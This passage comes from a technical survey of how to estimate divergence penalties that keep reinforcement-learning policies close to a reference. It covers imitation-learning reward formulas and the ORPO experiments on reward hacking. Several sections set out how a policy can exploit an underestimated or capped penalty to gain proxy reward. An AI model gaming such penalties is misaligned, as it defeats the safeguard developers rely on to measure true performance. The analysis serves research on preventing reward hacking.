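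They also suggest tests that don't require knowing the true value. One is additivity, which means the estimate should double for two independent copies of a problem. On images, the classifier-like estimators failed this test when the mutual information was high. The test suits a penalty well because an estimate that is wrong by a constant factor only changes the effective λ, while one that stops being additive penalizes the largest departures too little.

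*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about e^KL reference samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate a policy's averages by reweighting. That is about 3,000 samples here, but the rule holds only on a logarithmic scale, and 91% of datasets of that size still have no point above 4. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) instead gives conditions in terms of χ² + 1, which is 8.9 million here.

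Policy training adds a third distribution, because the classifier learns from one policy's samples and then scores the next policy's. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, including penalties in reinforcement learning and occupancy matching. Suppose the policy's mean moves from 4 to 8 and developers know the log ratio between the old policy and the reference exactly. The paper's theorem implies that a distribution-free 99% confidence interval for the average of that log ratio over the new policy, based on a thousand samples, will usually be at least 26 nats wide. The ordinary average of the same samples would have a standard error of 0.13 nats. The interval is much wider because it must allow for a policy that does something extremely different once in a thousand steps, as an optimized policy might.

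### Which errors a policy can exploit

When the samples are separable, training time and regularization strength determine the size of the logits, rather than the data. Stopping early or regularizing strongly keeps the logits too close to zero, which makes the penalty too low.

Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, trained an ordinary binary classifier to estimate the KL divergence between two narrow normal distributions. The true divergence was 200 nats, and the estimate was 22. When they moved the distributions further apart, to a true divergence of 356 nats, the estimate fell to 20, so a policy making that move would have incurred no additional penalty.

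Overfitting usually has the opposite effect on the training points. The logits on the policy's own samples become too large, and so does the penalty. In the running example, a slope of 8 instead of 4 has the same effect on a KL penalty as doubling λ. If the error is similar everywhere, the policy stays closer to the reference than the developers intended and gives up proxy reward, but the error gives it no incentive to move away. But a classifier that has memorized particular samples makes the penalty too high at points the policy has visited and may make it lower at points it hasn't, which would reward moving to unfamiliar behaviour.

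Attempts to prevent overfitting can produce estimates that are far too low. Srivastava and colleagues tried a published correction for overfitted ratio estimators on a problem with a true value of 100 nats, and the best estimate was 1.6 nats.

Unequal sample sizes add a constant to the logits, which is positive or negative depending on which sample is larger. With 100,000 reference samples and 1,000 policy samples, the constant is harmless under a KL penalty but makes the ratios in a chi-squared penalty a hundred times too small, unless developers correct for it. The correction may not be enough for a real classifier, which can reach 99% accuracy here by labeling every sample "reference". *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) compared a classifier with a method that learns the ratio directly, using the same kind of decision trees for both. The direct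 method was more accurate in nearly all settings, and its advantage was clearest when the sample sizes were unbalanced.

### Bridges across the gap

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to replace one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They write the ratio as a product,

p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_K/q),

where each intermediate distribution m is close to its neighbours. To get samples from the intermediates, they blend random pairs of samples from p and q in changing proportions or, for discrete data, swap some of the coordinates. They then train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and add up the logits. In their one-parameter problem, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On normal distributions in 320 dimensions it gave accurate estimates up to 80 nats.

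In the running example, intermediates with means of 3, 2 and 1 would leave only 0.5 nats between neighbours. The last classifier would separate means of 1 and 0, with a log ratio of x − 0.5. But developers need the total log ratio at the policy's samples, around x = 4, where this classifier's term contributes 3.5 of the 8 nats. Fewer than one in a thousand of its training samples lie above 4. Because the true log ratio is linear, a linear classifier would extrapolate correctly there, but a neural network might not.

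Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. Three years later, all three worked with Srivastava and Han to show that the mismatch can cause harm. In a test with three intermediate distributions, each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but wrong on samples from p and q, and the sum of the classifiers' estimates was also wrong on those samples.

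The alternative in that paper is a single multinomial classifier that assigns each sample to p, q or one of the auxiliary distributions. The log ratio is the difference between the logits for p and q. Because the classifier trains on all the samples together, this formula holds wherever any of the distributions has samples, so a broad auxiliary distribution can fill the gap between p and q. The table gives Srivastava and colleagues' estimates in nats, rounded.

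| Dimensions | True value | Binary classifier | Flow features | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 15 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 14 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 14 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 9 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 11 | 100 | 217 |

The "flow features" column refers to the method of Choi and colleagues, who pass both sets of samples through an invertible network before classifying them. This preserves the ratio at every point and gave better estimates in their own tests. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map also preserves the divergence, so it can't bring the distributions closer together.

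The multinomial results are impressive, but they come from favourable problems. The classifier used quadratic logits, which can represent the log ratio of two normal distributions exactly, though it also did well on heavier-tailed distributions that its logits could not match. In one such case it estimated 114 nats when the true value was 103. Srivastava and colleagues prove no error bounds and note that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result. The distributions in these tests also stayed fixed, whereas a policy changes during training and may leave the region that the auxiliary samples cover.

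Recent work has mostly developed the idea of a path between the distributions. With infinitely many intermediate distributions, the sum of logits becomes an integral along the path. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) provides theoretical guarantees that earlier path methods lacked. The integral takes a lot of compute to evaluate, which is a serious drawback for a penalty that developers must calculate for every policy sample. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) avoids numerical solvers, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the integral in a single step.

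Telescoping also depends on the choice of intermediate distributions. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) finds that it can lose much of its benefit when the divergences of the steps add up to more than the direct divergence. Amalanshu and colleagues argue that intermediate distributions make training easier but do not remove the gap when the ratio is evaluated. Adding samples from the evaluation distribution to the training data reduced the error on their benchmarks. For a policy, that would mean training the ratio estimator on samples from the updated policy before using the penalty to score that policy.

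*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) estimates the ratio using samples from only one distribution, together with the score (the gradient of the log density) of the other. This could suit a reference that is a generative model with a known score, but not one that exists only as recordings.

### Relative ratios

Developers can also settle for a less ambitious quantity. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, compare the policy with a mixture that already contains some of the policy:

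r_α = p / (αp + (1 − α)q).

This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, however rare a point is under the reference. Yamada and colleagues show that the error of their divergence estimate scales with the ratio's largest value, so a smaller maximum makes the estimate more reliable. In the running example with α = 0.01, the chi-squared divergence from the policy to the mixture is about 77. If the ratio were known exactly, a thousand policy samples would estimate this divergence with a standard error of at most 1.6, because no sample can contribute more than 100.

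Xu and colleagues prefer the version with α = 0.5. They trained the same small network to learn the relative and ordinary ratios from a thousand samples of each of two normal distributions. When the means were 8 apart, the distributions hardly overlapped, and the distance computed from the relative ratio was almost exactly its theoretical maximum. The distance computed from the ordinary ratio was far below its maximum because the network had badly underestimated the ratio where the reference had few samples.

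The contaminated reference in McAllester and Stratos's proof is the same mixture with α = 1/N. The KL divergence between the policy and this mixture is at most ln N, so choosing α = 1/N gives up the part of the divergence that N samples are too few to certify.

However, the relative chi-squared penalty hardly distinguishes a distant policy from a more distant one. If the policy's mean moves from 4 to 8, the ordinary KL divergence rises from 8 to 32 nats. With α = 0.01, the relative chi-squared divergence rises only from 77 to 99, and it cannot exceed 99.

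## When the estimated penalty stops rising

Once a policy reaches the maximum penalty, moving further from the reference doesn't increase it. A penalty may have a maximum because the divergence itself is bounded, as Jensen–Shannon is, because the classifier's logit levels off while the true log ratio keeps growing, or because designers clip the penalty to keep training stable. A better classifier can raise the logit, but it can't raise the maximum of a bounded divergence or a limit set by designers.

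### The exploitation condition

Let c be the largest penalty that the estimator gives at any point. Compare a behaviour x with ordinary behaviour that has a penalty of zero and a proxy reward of R₀. The adjusted reward of x is at least R(x) − λc, so x comes out ahead whenever

R(x) − R₀ > λc,

however far it lies from the reference. With the exact penalty g(x), the gain would have to exceed λg(x). The policy can therefore exploit the ceiling wherever the gain lies between λc and λg(x).

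Suppose the true log ratio at x is 10 but the classifier's logit is 3. The estimated KL penalty is then 3 instead of 10, so with λ = 1, a behaviour that gains 5 units of proxy reward raises the penalized objective when it should lower it. A chi-squared penalty would be estimated at 20 instead of about 22,000. ORPO takes the square root of chi-squared, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. For a policy that spent all its time at such points, the true value would be 148 and the estimate 4.4.

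Behaviours at the penalty's ceiling all receive the same penalty, so among them optimization favours the one with the most proxy reward, as it would with no penalty.

A ceiling does no harm if λc exceeds any gain in proxy reward that the policy could make. If the largest possible gain is 5 and the ceiling is 3, λ must be at least 1.67, which also penalizes harmless improvements more heavily. Even then, the average penalty depends on how much time the policy spends at the ceiling. If a hack takes up 1% of the policy's time, it adds 0.10 to the exact KL penalty in the example above but only 0.03 to the estimate. A hack that raises the average proxy reward by 0.05 would then be worthwhile under the estimated penalty but not under the exact one. This could happen if a brief strange action leads to long stretches of well-rewarded, normal-looking behaviour.

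### A divergence with a maximum

A Jensen–Shannon penalty never exceeds 0.693λ, even when the policy has no overlap with the reference. Differentiating the divergence, as for KL, gives a penalty of ½ ln(2w/(1 + w)) at a point with density ratio w, which is 0.322 at a log ratio of 3 and 0.347 at a log ratio of 10. Even with a perfect classifier and a correct estimate, the divergence hardly distinguishes a large departure from an enormous one. Relative ratios share this property by design.

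### A logit that levels off

Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Asymptotic Optimality*, studied systems that classify a video as early as possible. These systems add up evidence frame by frame and stop when the log ratio between two classes passes a threshold, so they need accurate estimates of large log ratios. The researchers tested estimators on two pairs of normal distributions in 128 dimensions, drawing each sequence of 50 samples from one distribution in a pair. The true log ratio at the end of a sequence averages 50 nats for the closer pair and 200 for the more distant pair. Existing estimators levelled off below the true log ratios when those were large.

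Ebihara and colleagues blame what they call overnormalization. Many networks pass their internal values through functions with a limited range, or rescale them to a standard size. Others average the evidence over time, although a log ratio should grow as evidence accumulates. Weight decay, a training term that keeps the network's weights small, made the errors worse in every model they tried. Increasing the training set from 80,000 sequences to a million did not help, whereas more data does help with the density chasm, though the amount needed can be impractical. Changing the architecture did reduce the error, using either an activation function with unlimited range or a pooling layer that sums the evidence and divides by a constant.

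A discriminator can have the same weakness. If its last layer adds up 100 internal values between −1 and 1, each with a weight of 0.03, the logit cannot exceed 3 for any input.

Too little training has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues point out that the estimated ratio should grow without limit where the reference policy never goes. ORPO's original classifier received too few gradient updates per iteration for this to happen, and ORPO's policy still visited some regions that the reference policy covered poorly. In a pandemic simulator and a glucose-control task, the classifier's outputs stayed small for every policy. Liu and colleagues found no visits to unseen state-action pairs in either task, so the small outputs may have been correct, but they also suggest that the classifier may have been undertrained or unable to capture rare events.

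### Reward formulas

In adversarial imitation learning, the formula that turns the logit into a reward can add its own ceiling. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared four formulas in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study that trained more than 500,000 policies. The table below gives these four and the reward from Adversarial Motion Priors (*AMP*, 2021), a method for teaching simulated characters to move naturally. The last row is a formula that Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found by automated search.

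Imitation papers usually define D as the probability that a sample came from the reference, the reverse of the convention used so far. In the table, D_ref is that probability. For the best classifier, D_ref equals 1/(1 + e^d), where d is still the log ratio of policy to reference.

| Reward | In terms of d | d = −3 | d = 0 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln D_ref | −ln(1 + e^d) | −0.05 | −0.69 | −3.05 | −10.0 |
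| −ln(1 − D_ref), used in GAIL | ln(1 + e^(−d)) | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Their sum, used in AIRL | −d | 3 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| FAIRL | d e^(−d) | −60.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| AMP | 1 − (1 − D_ref)² | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| DAIL | ½ sigmoid(−d)(1 + tanh(−d)) | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The reward in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is nearly flat at points far from the reference, where a penalty needs to rise. A policy that lowers its log ratio to the reference from 10 to 3 gains less than 0.05 in reward. The reward grows without limit only at points the policy visits far less often than the reference does, so it draws the policy towards reference behaviour it has missed. If developers add this reward to a proxy with weight λ, a policy that already matches the reference can lose at most 0.69λ per step by moving away from it.

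The formula ln D_ref has the opposite shape: it is flat at neglected points and falls almost in proportion to d as the policy departs from the reference. AIRL's reward, the sum of the two formulas, is −d, the KL penalty with its sign reversed, and has no flat part. With either ln D_ref or AIRL's reward, only the logit or clipping can cap the penalty for departing from the reference, so both are better suited to use as a penalty alongside a proxy reward.

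FAIRL's reward peaks at d = 1, where the policy visits a point 2.7 times as often as the reference, and falls sharply at points the policy visits much less often than the reference does. A policy can avoid this drop by staying somewhere the reference never goes, where the reward is just above zero. FAIRL performed much worse than the other reward functions in Orsini and colleagues' first large comparison, and they suspect the exponential term is the cause.

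The sign of the reward also matters when the policy can end an episode early, for example by falling over. With ln D_ref, the reward is negative at every step, so falling early can give a higher total than imitating well. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total is −69 for a thousand steps of perfect imitation, but −29 for ten steps of clumsy movement at d = 3 followed by a fall. GAIL's formula is always positive, so it favours long episodes. On tasks with variable episode lengths, it did much better than the other formulas until Orsini and colleagues added an "absorbing state", which removes the incentive to lengthen or shorten an episode. Its advantage then disappeared, so much of its earlier success had come from the bonus for surviving.

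This complicates comparisons between formulas. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found that a positive logarithmic reward worked well in typical control tasks. Orsini and colleagues found that, with the absorbing state, AIRL's formula was best for demonstrations from a trained policy and GAIL's was best for human demonstrations.

### The Adversarial Motion Priors reward

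The AMP discriminator learns by least squares to output a score of 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's motion. The style reward is

r = max[0, 1 − 0.25(score − 1)²].

At a point with policy density p and reference density q, the score that minimizes the squared error is (q − p)/(q + p). Substituting this gives r = 1 − (p/(p + q))², the expression in the table.

*AMP* uses a least-squares loss because the usual logistic loss can leave a policy with vanishing gradients once the sigmoid saturates. But the best least-squares score also approaches −1 as the policy moves away from the data, and the reward, which always lies between 0 and 1, flattens near zero.

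The character's full reward is a weighted sum of this style reward and a task reward, such as one for reaching a target. A character that moves exactly like the recordings has a style reward of 0.75, so it can lose at most 0.75 per step by moving unnaturally. With equal weights, any motion that gains more than 0.75 in task reward raises the total, however unnatural it looks. If the task reward also lies between 0 and 1, such a gain is possible only where the task reward for natural motion is below 0.25. Doubling the task weight lowers the required gain to 0.375.

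### Clipping and the search for a better formula

Designers often clip rewards because their reinforcement learning algorithm requires it. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022), part of the reward is the logarithm of an estimated density of the expert's transitions, and values below −15 are raised to −15. A transition with a log density of −150 therefore gets the same penalty as one at −15. The clipped reward still guides the policy within the range, which may be enough for pure imitation.

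Orsini and colleagues tested clipping directly. It helped FAIRL considerably and GAIL's formula slightly, but not the other two.

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula instead of deriving one from a divergence. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined and modified formulas written as code, starting from the first four in the table. The researchers used each of 200 candidates as the reward for training a policy in a simplified Space Invaders game. They kept the candidates whose policies ended closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples of one distribution must move to match the other.

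The winner, DAIL, reduced that distance by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalized score by 12.5%. It also did well on games and simulated robots that the search had not used, although AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median on the robots. Separate searches produced similar S-shaped curves.

DAIL's reward is close to zero once the estimated log ratio d exceeds about 1.8, the value at which the policy visits a point six times as often as the expert. During training, most estimates of d lay between 0 and 1, with a tail reaching about 2 that Chirra and colleagues attribute to near-random behaviour. They argue that GAIL's formula adds noise by still rewarding that tail. At d = 2, GAIL's reward is 0.13, about a fifth of its value when the policy and expert visit a point equally often, while DAIL's is 0.002. In a comparison of S-shaped formulas, those that were less flat in the tail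 did worse.

So an early plateau can help when imitation is the only goal, because all the remaining reward comes from behaving more like the expert. The same plateau would be a weakness if the penalty were combined with a proxy reward. A policy that matches the expert would lose at most 0.25λ per step by deviating from the expert's behavior, and it would lose nearly all of that by the time the density ratio reached six.

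### When the discriminator separates everything

Even without a competing reward, a plateau is a problem if all of the policy's behaviour lies on it. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, describe this as common early in training, especially on rough terrain and in manipulation tasks. The discriminator soon classifies every sample with near-total confidence, so the policy gets no signal about which attempts were better. One remedy is to train the discriminator to estimate a Wasserstein distance, which keeps growing as two distributions move apart.

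Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, studied the AMP discriminator on a humanoid walking task. In two of their experiments, they paused the policy partway through training and kept training only the discriminator, using a logistic loss instead of least squares.

In one of these experiments, Diwan and colleagues froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million training samples, then recorded the rewards of its motions over several runs while the discriminator kept learning. The rewards varied widely, though less when the policy had trained longer. The researchers take this as evidence that the reward is unstable, but the policy chooses its actions partly at random, so some of the variation may reflect real differences between the motions.

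In a test for perfect discrimination, the policy was paused after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and the discriminator was retrained to separate the policy's motions from 74 recorded clips. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations. Its output, D_ref, fell to zero on the policy's motions, and so did the gradient of D_ref with respect to the input. A reward of ln D_ref then becomes a huge negative number, while a reward of D_ref becomes nearly constant. A constant reward favors no action over another, so on average it does not change the policy. If a proxy reward were added to it, the proxy alone would determine what the policy learned.

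This shows that the discriminator can find a perfect boundary, but in normal AMP training the policy faces a discriminator that has had only a few updates since the policy last changed. The zero gradient also matters less than it would for an image generator, because the policy never receives it. The sigmoid can hide useful differences, since it maps logits of −8 and −12 to nearly zero. A reward based on the raw logit would keep those differences, but when the samples are separable, they may reflect training time more than the data. Diwan and colleagues say it is unclear why adversarial methods still work about as well as the alternatives.

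They also added noise to recorded motions and looked at the discriminator's output. The output fell on average as the motions moved further from the data, as it should, but its spread was large compared with the mean. Some distorted motions therefore scored much better than others at the same distance, which is the kind of error a policy could exploit.

### NEAR's fixed energy model

NEAR replaces the discriminator with a model trained on the expert's data alone. Training adds random noise to recorded transitions between states, at 50 levels from very strong to almost none. The network learns to assign each noisy transition a single number, its energy, whose gradient points back towards the original transition. Diwan and colleagues choose the sign so that a higher energy means the transition is closer to the data. They freeze the network before policy training and use the energy as the reward.

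Strong noise spreads the data widely, so even a policy that still moves poorly gets a reward that changes with its motion. As the policy improves, the algorithm switches to energies for weaker noise, which give a more exact target. Those energies are unreliable further from the data, and the policy's reward often dropped after a switch.

AMP had a lower average pose error than NEAR on four of six motions, NEAR's was slightly lower on running, and the two tied on walking. NEAR's motions were usually closer to the expert's in smoothness.

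A fixed reward brings back the risk of exploitation. If the energy is too high for some unnatural posture, nothing corrects it when the policy settles there, whereas a discriminator retrained on the policy's samples would lower the reward for that posture. Adding noise in every direction gives the model some training around the recorded motions, but not everywhere a policy can go. Pose error is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the learned reward. NEAR's errors were close to AMP's on most motions, which is evidence against severe exploitation on those motions. They were clearly worse on the two motions learned from a single clip, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to the lack of data.

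Even a perfectly learned energy replaces only the ln q term of the KL divergence, which is the policy's average of ln p minus its average of ln q. A policy that maximizes ln q alone does best by staying at the most common behaviour. In the two-state traffic example, the car would never stop on the ramp, although human drivers spend 10% of their time stopped there. Some of NEAR's results fit this pattern. Its "mummy walk" averaged 0.33 metres per second, with large differences between runs, while the expert averaged 0.73.

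Adding a task reward can pull such a policy away from the expert's speed. When Diwan and colleagues rewarded the running character for staying upright and moving forward, its speed rose from 3.5 to 4.9 metres per second, compared with the expert's 3.55, while its pose error hardly changed. An accurate penalty with the same weight might also have allowed the extra speed, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the energy was wrong.

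NEAR's penalty is also capped. To keep rewards in a fixed range, its implementation subtracts a recent average and passes the result through tanh, so any motion far worse than that average scores about −1.

Score-Matching Motion Priors also uses a frozen model, in this case a diffusion model trained on reference motions. The method adds noise to the policy's motion and uses the model to predict that noise. Large prediction errors mean the motion is unfamiliar. According to *ExpertGen* (2026), the method turns these errors into a bounded reward, so the reward must also flatten far from the data. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes a version that divides each error by its running mean. If that mean tracks the policy's own errors, a policy could drift away slowly until all its errors doubled, and still receive the same reward as before once the mean had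 doubled too.

Some energy models also have an arbitrary offset in each state. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) finds that its raw energy ranks actions correctly within a state but isn't comparable between states, which makes it a noisy reward. A policy could also increase its reward by moving to states with high offsets. The method removes the offset by subtracting the average energy of a set of reference actions in the same state.

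## Occupancy penalties against reward hacking: what the experiments show

The most direct test of a learned penalty is to combine it with a proxy reward that policies tend to hack, then measure the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this test with their algorithm, ORPO. Liu and colleagues later repeated it but trained the discriminator for longer. If errors in the estimate affect what policies learn, the longer training should change how the policies behave.

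### The guarantee behind ORPO

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy acceptable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Let G be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference, and T its gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

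T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

To prove the bound, we standardize the proxy and true rewards under the reference and call them z̃ and z. The policy's average of z̃ − rz is G − rT, which equals the reference's average of (w − 1)(z̃ − rz), where w is the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² (the root mean square of w − 1) times √(1 − r²) (the root mean square of z̃ − rz). Rearranging gives the bound.

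A policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. That bound may still be negative. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. Penalties on action probabilities alone do worse. For a broad class of them, they prove that a policy can improve the penalized objective while its true reward falls below the reference policy's.

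The bound uses the true divergence, but ORPO only estimates it. Suppose r is 0.6 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If chi-squared is 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.18 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 4, the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 1.0. If a classifier estimates 1.25 when the true value is 4, a possibly harmful policy would look safe. The bound also fails if the policy visits anything the reference never does.

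Two practical adjustments keep ORPO stable. It clips the penalty, because training runs without a limit crashed with numerical errors. In the pandemic task described below, the limit was only 0.1, or 1.25 standard deviations of the proxy reward, so a hack that raised the proxy reward by more than that per step could outweigh the penalty. Yet making the limit ten times smaller or larger changed the median true reward by less than 0.1. ORPO also drops the top and bottom 1% of ratios when it averages them to estimate chi-squared. This lowers the estimate if a rare behaviour has a huge ratio, which raises the penalty at each point because the estimate is in the penalty's denominator.

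### The original results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic simulator and four other environments:

- In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated epidemic, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
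- In the tomato gridworld, a robot waters plants, but one square makes every plant look watered, and the proxy rewards the robot for standing there.
- In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.

The language-model task needs no discriminator. For the other four tasks, the table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands. "Action" means a penalty on action probabilities, and "occupancy" means the learned penalty on state-action pairs.

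| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action χ² | Occupancy χ² | Occupancy KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −11.73 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 6.86 |

Policies trained without a penalty hacked the proxy in all four tasks, while those trained with either occupancy penalty beat the reference in all four. The glucose task shows most clearly why occupancy matters, because a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its action probabilities, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the traffic task, however, the action penalty did nearly as well as the learned penalty.

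These results are for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that developers could not do this in practice. The results depend heavily on the weight. In the traffic environment, with the chi-squared occupancy penalty, the median was −54 thousand at a weight of 0.00001 and −1.15 thousand at 0.00004. At 0.0002 it fell to −1.85 thousand, closer to the reference.

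In the traffic experiment, a KL penalty on states alone gave a median of −1.34 thousand and a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand. Four seeds near the median and one at about −58 thousand, which is what policies get with no penalty, would produce that spread. So one of the five runs probably hacked the proxy completely.

The penalty weight in that run was right at the threshold, so the discriminator may not be to blame. At half the weight, the median run hacked the proxy, and at two and a half times the weight, the spread almost disappeared. A single bad seed can also occur without any learned estimator. In the language-model task, where the penalty is computed from exact probabilities, one of five runs with a KL penalty hacked the proxy. Its responses won only 12% of comparisons against the reference model's, while the median run won 51.5%.

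### Was the discriminator accurate?

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator directly by plotting its output against the exact log ratio of the state occupancies for a policy trained with ORPO in the glucose task. The two agreed well, which is good evidence that the method can work. But the plot covers only one policy, which the penalty had already kept fairly close to the reference, and an estimator is most likely to fail on policies that have moved far away. The plot also leaves out actions, although the best glucose result used state-action pairs.

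In traffic, by contrast, the original discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, the chance level, which Liu and colleagues blame on too few updates.

That explanation is plausible, but the loss should also be near chance if the policies are alike. Training starts from the reference policy, and a penalty that works keeps the policy close to human driving. Even in the earlier example of a policy that spends 2% of its time in a state with a density ratio of 1,000, a perfect classifier would have a loss of 1.37.

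The original discriminator must have learned something, because the penalty weight made such a difference. A constant penalty has no effect at any weight, so quadrupling the weight could not otherwise have stopped the car from parking on the ramp. Nor did ORPO's traffic policy hack the proxy in Liu and colleagues' own runs, where its true reward was −666 and the reference's was −1,004. (Their reward scale differs from the original paper's.)

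### Training the discriminator for longer

Liu and colleagues then ran ORPO with the same network but trained the discriminator far more. In the traffic task, they made 200 passes over each batch, and the discriminator's loss fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2 within an iteration. The run took about 10 hours instead of 5. In the glucose task, the run time rose from 7 hours to 37, but the loss hardly improved.

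The share of time that policies spent on state-action pairs the reference policy never visited fell from 0.000382 to 0.000184 in traffic, and from 0.00025 to 0.0000309, a factor of eight, in the tomato gridworld. The true reward rose from −12.84 to −11.06 in the pandemic task, where the reference policy scored −12.01, but fell from −666 to −799 in traffic.

In the pandemic task, the first policy's true reward was −12.84, below the reference's −12.26, which counts as reward hacking. The second policy's was above the reference. But the first policy's low reward could come from the choice of weight or from unlucky seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported −11.17 for the original algorithm on this task, and at two and a half times the best weight they found a median of −11.65, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 2. Avoiding unseen pairs can't explain the improvement either, since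 Liu and colleagues found no such pairs in this task.

In traffic, the lower loss may partly reflect memorization, since it is a training loss. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 weights between the layers, and was trained on 40,000 samples from each source. Successive moments in a traffic simulation look alike, so the network could do well by recognizing individual runs. The pseudocode for Liu and colleagues' own method also reuses the same reference runs in every iteration, while ORPO's original pseudocode collects new ones. Still, each update used about 16,000 samples, so 200 passes amount to only several hundred updates, which makes memorization less likely to explain the whole drop.

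The first iteration would be a good test because the policy is then identical to the reference, so no classifier can average a loss below 1.386 on fresh data. A much lower training loss at that point could only come from memorization. In later iterations, developers could measure the loss on whole runs held out of training. If it were still 0.2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be at least 0.59 nats, close to its maximum of 0.693. The policy would then hardly overlap with human driving, even though its true reward was better. That is possible if the policy accelerates slightly differently at every moment, since the discriminator's input includes actions as well as states.

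Memorization could also explain the fall in unseen pairs. A classifier that recognizes particular reference runs gives high ratios to everything else, including ordinary driving, which acts like a larger penalty weight. The policy would then stay closer to the reference, visit fewer unfamiliar states and give up some true reward, as happened in traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same loss of true reward when they raised the weight above its best value. Running the original discriminator with a larger weight would help separate this explanation from greater accuracy. If that produced the same policy, greater accuracy would not be needed to explain the change.

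### How to tell whether a pair is unseen

The traffic figures for unseen pairs depend on a discriminator too. Liu and colleagues could not count visits because states and actions are continuous there, so they treated a pair as unseen if the discriminator's output for it was infinite or diverged numerically. In single-precision arithmetic, the estimated ratio overflows once the logit passes about 88.7. But 40,000 reference samples are too few to establish that a pair is much rarer than one in 40,000, which corresponds to a logit of about 11. An infinite output is therefore an extrapolation, and a different classifier could extrapolate differently. The two traffic shares are also small, corresponding to about 15 and 7 pairs in a batch of 40,000 samples.

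The tomato gridworld has few enough states to count visits directly. In such environments, Liu and colleagues' method uses the counts during training too, computing the ratio from them instead of using a discriminator. If their improved version of ORPO did the same, the eightfold fall came from replacing the learned estimate rather than from training it longer, which would be stronger evidence that errors in the estimate had let the policy into unfamiliar states. However, a penalty based on counts is infinite for exactly the pairs that the measure counts as unseen, so some fall was almost inevitable.

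These experiments show that the way developers estimate the ratio affects which policy training produces. They don't establish whether the policy moved toward behavior whose penalty was underestimated. To find out, researchers would have to measure the ratio independently at several points in training and check whether the underestimate grows as the policy collects more proxy reward. Without that measurement, either estimator exploitation or a penalty that was too weak could explain the traffic results.

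### Optimizing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues' main proposal is a different objective. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Once standardized, each such reward can be written as rz̃ + √(1 − r²)u, where u has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference. The proxy part contributes rG. The worst u is the one that penalizes the policy's departures from the reference most heavily, apart from those that the proxy already accounts for. The lowest possible gain in true reward is then

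rG − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G²)).

With r = 0.6, G = 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.25, the worst case is a gain of 0.20, slightly above ORPO's bound of 0.18. At a divergence of 4, the worst case is a loss of 0.79, compared with a loss of 1.0 under ORPO's bound. The formula gives the exact worst case, so no valid bound based on the same information can be higher. It still depends on the learned ratio, and underestimating chi-squared makes the worst case look better than it is.

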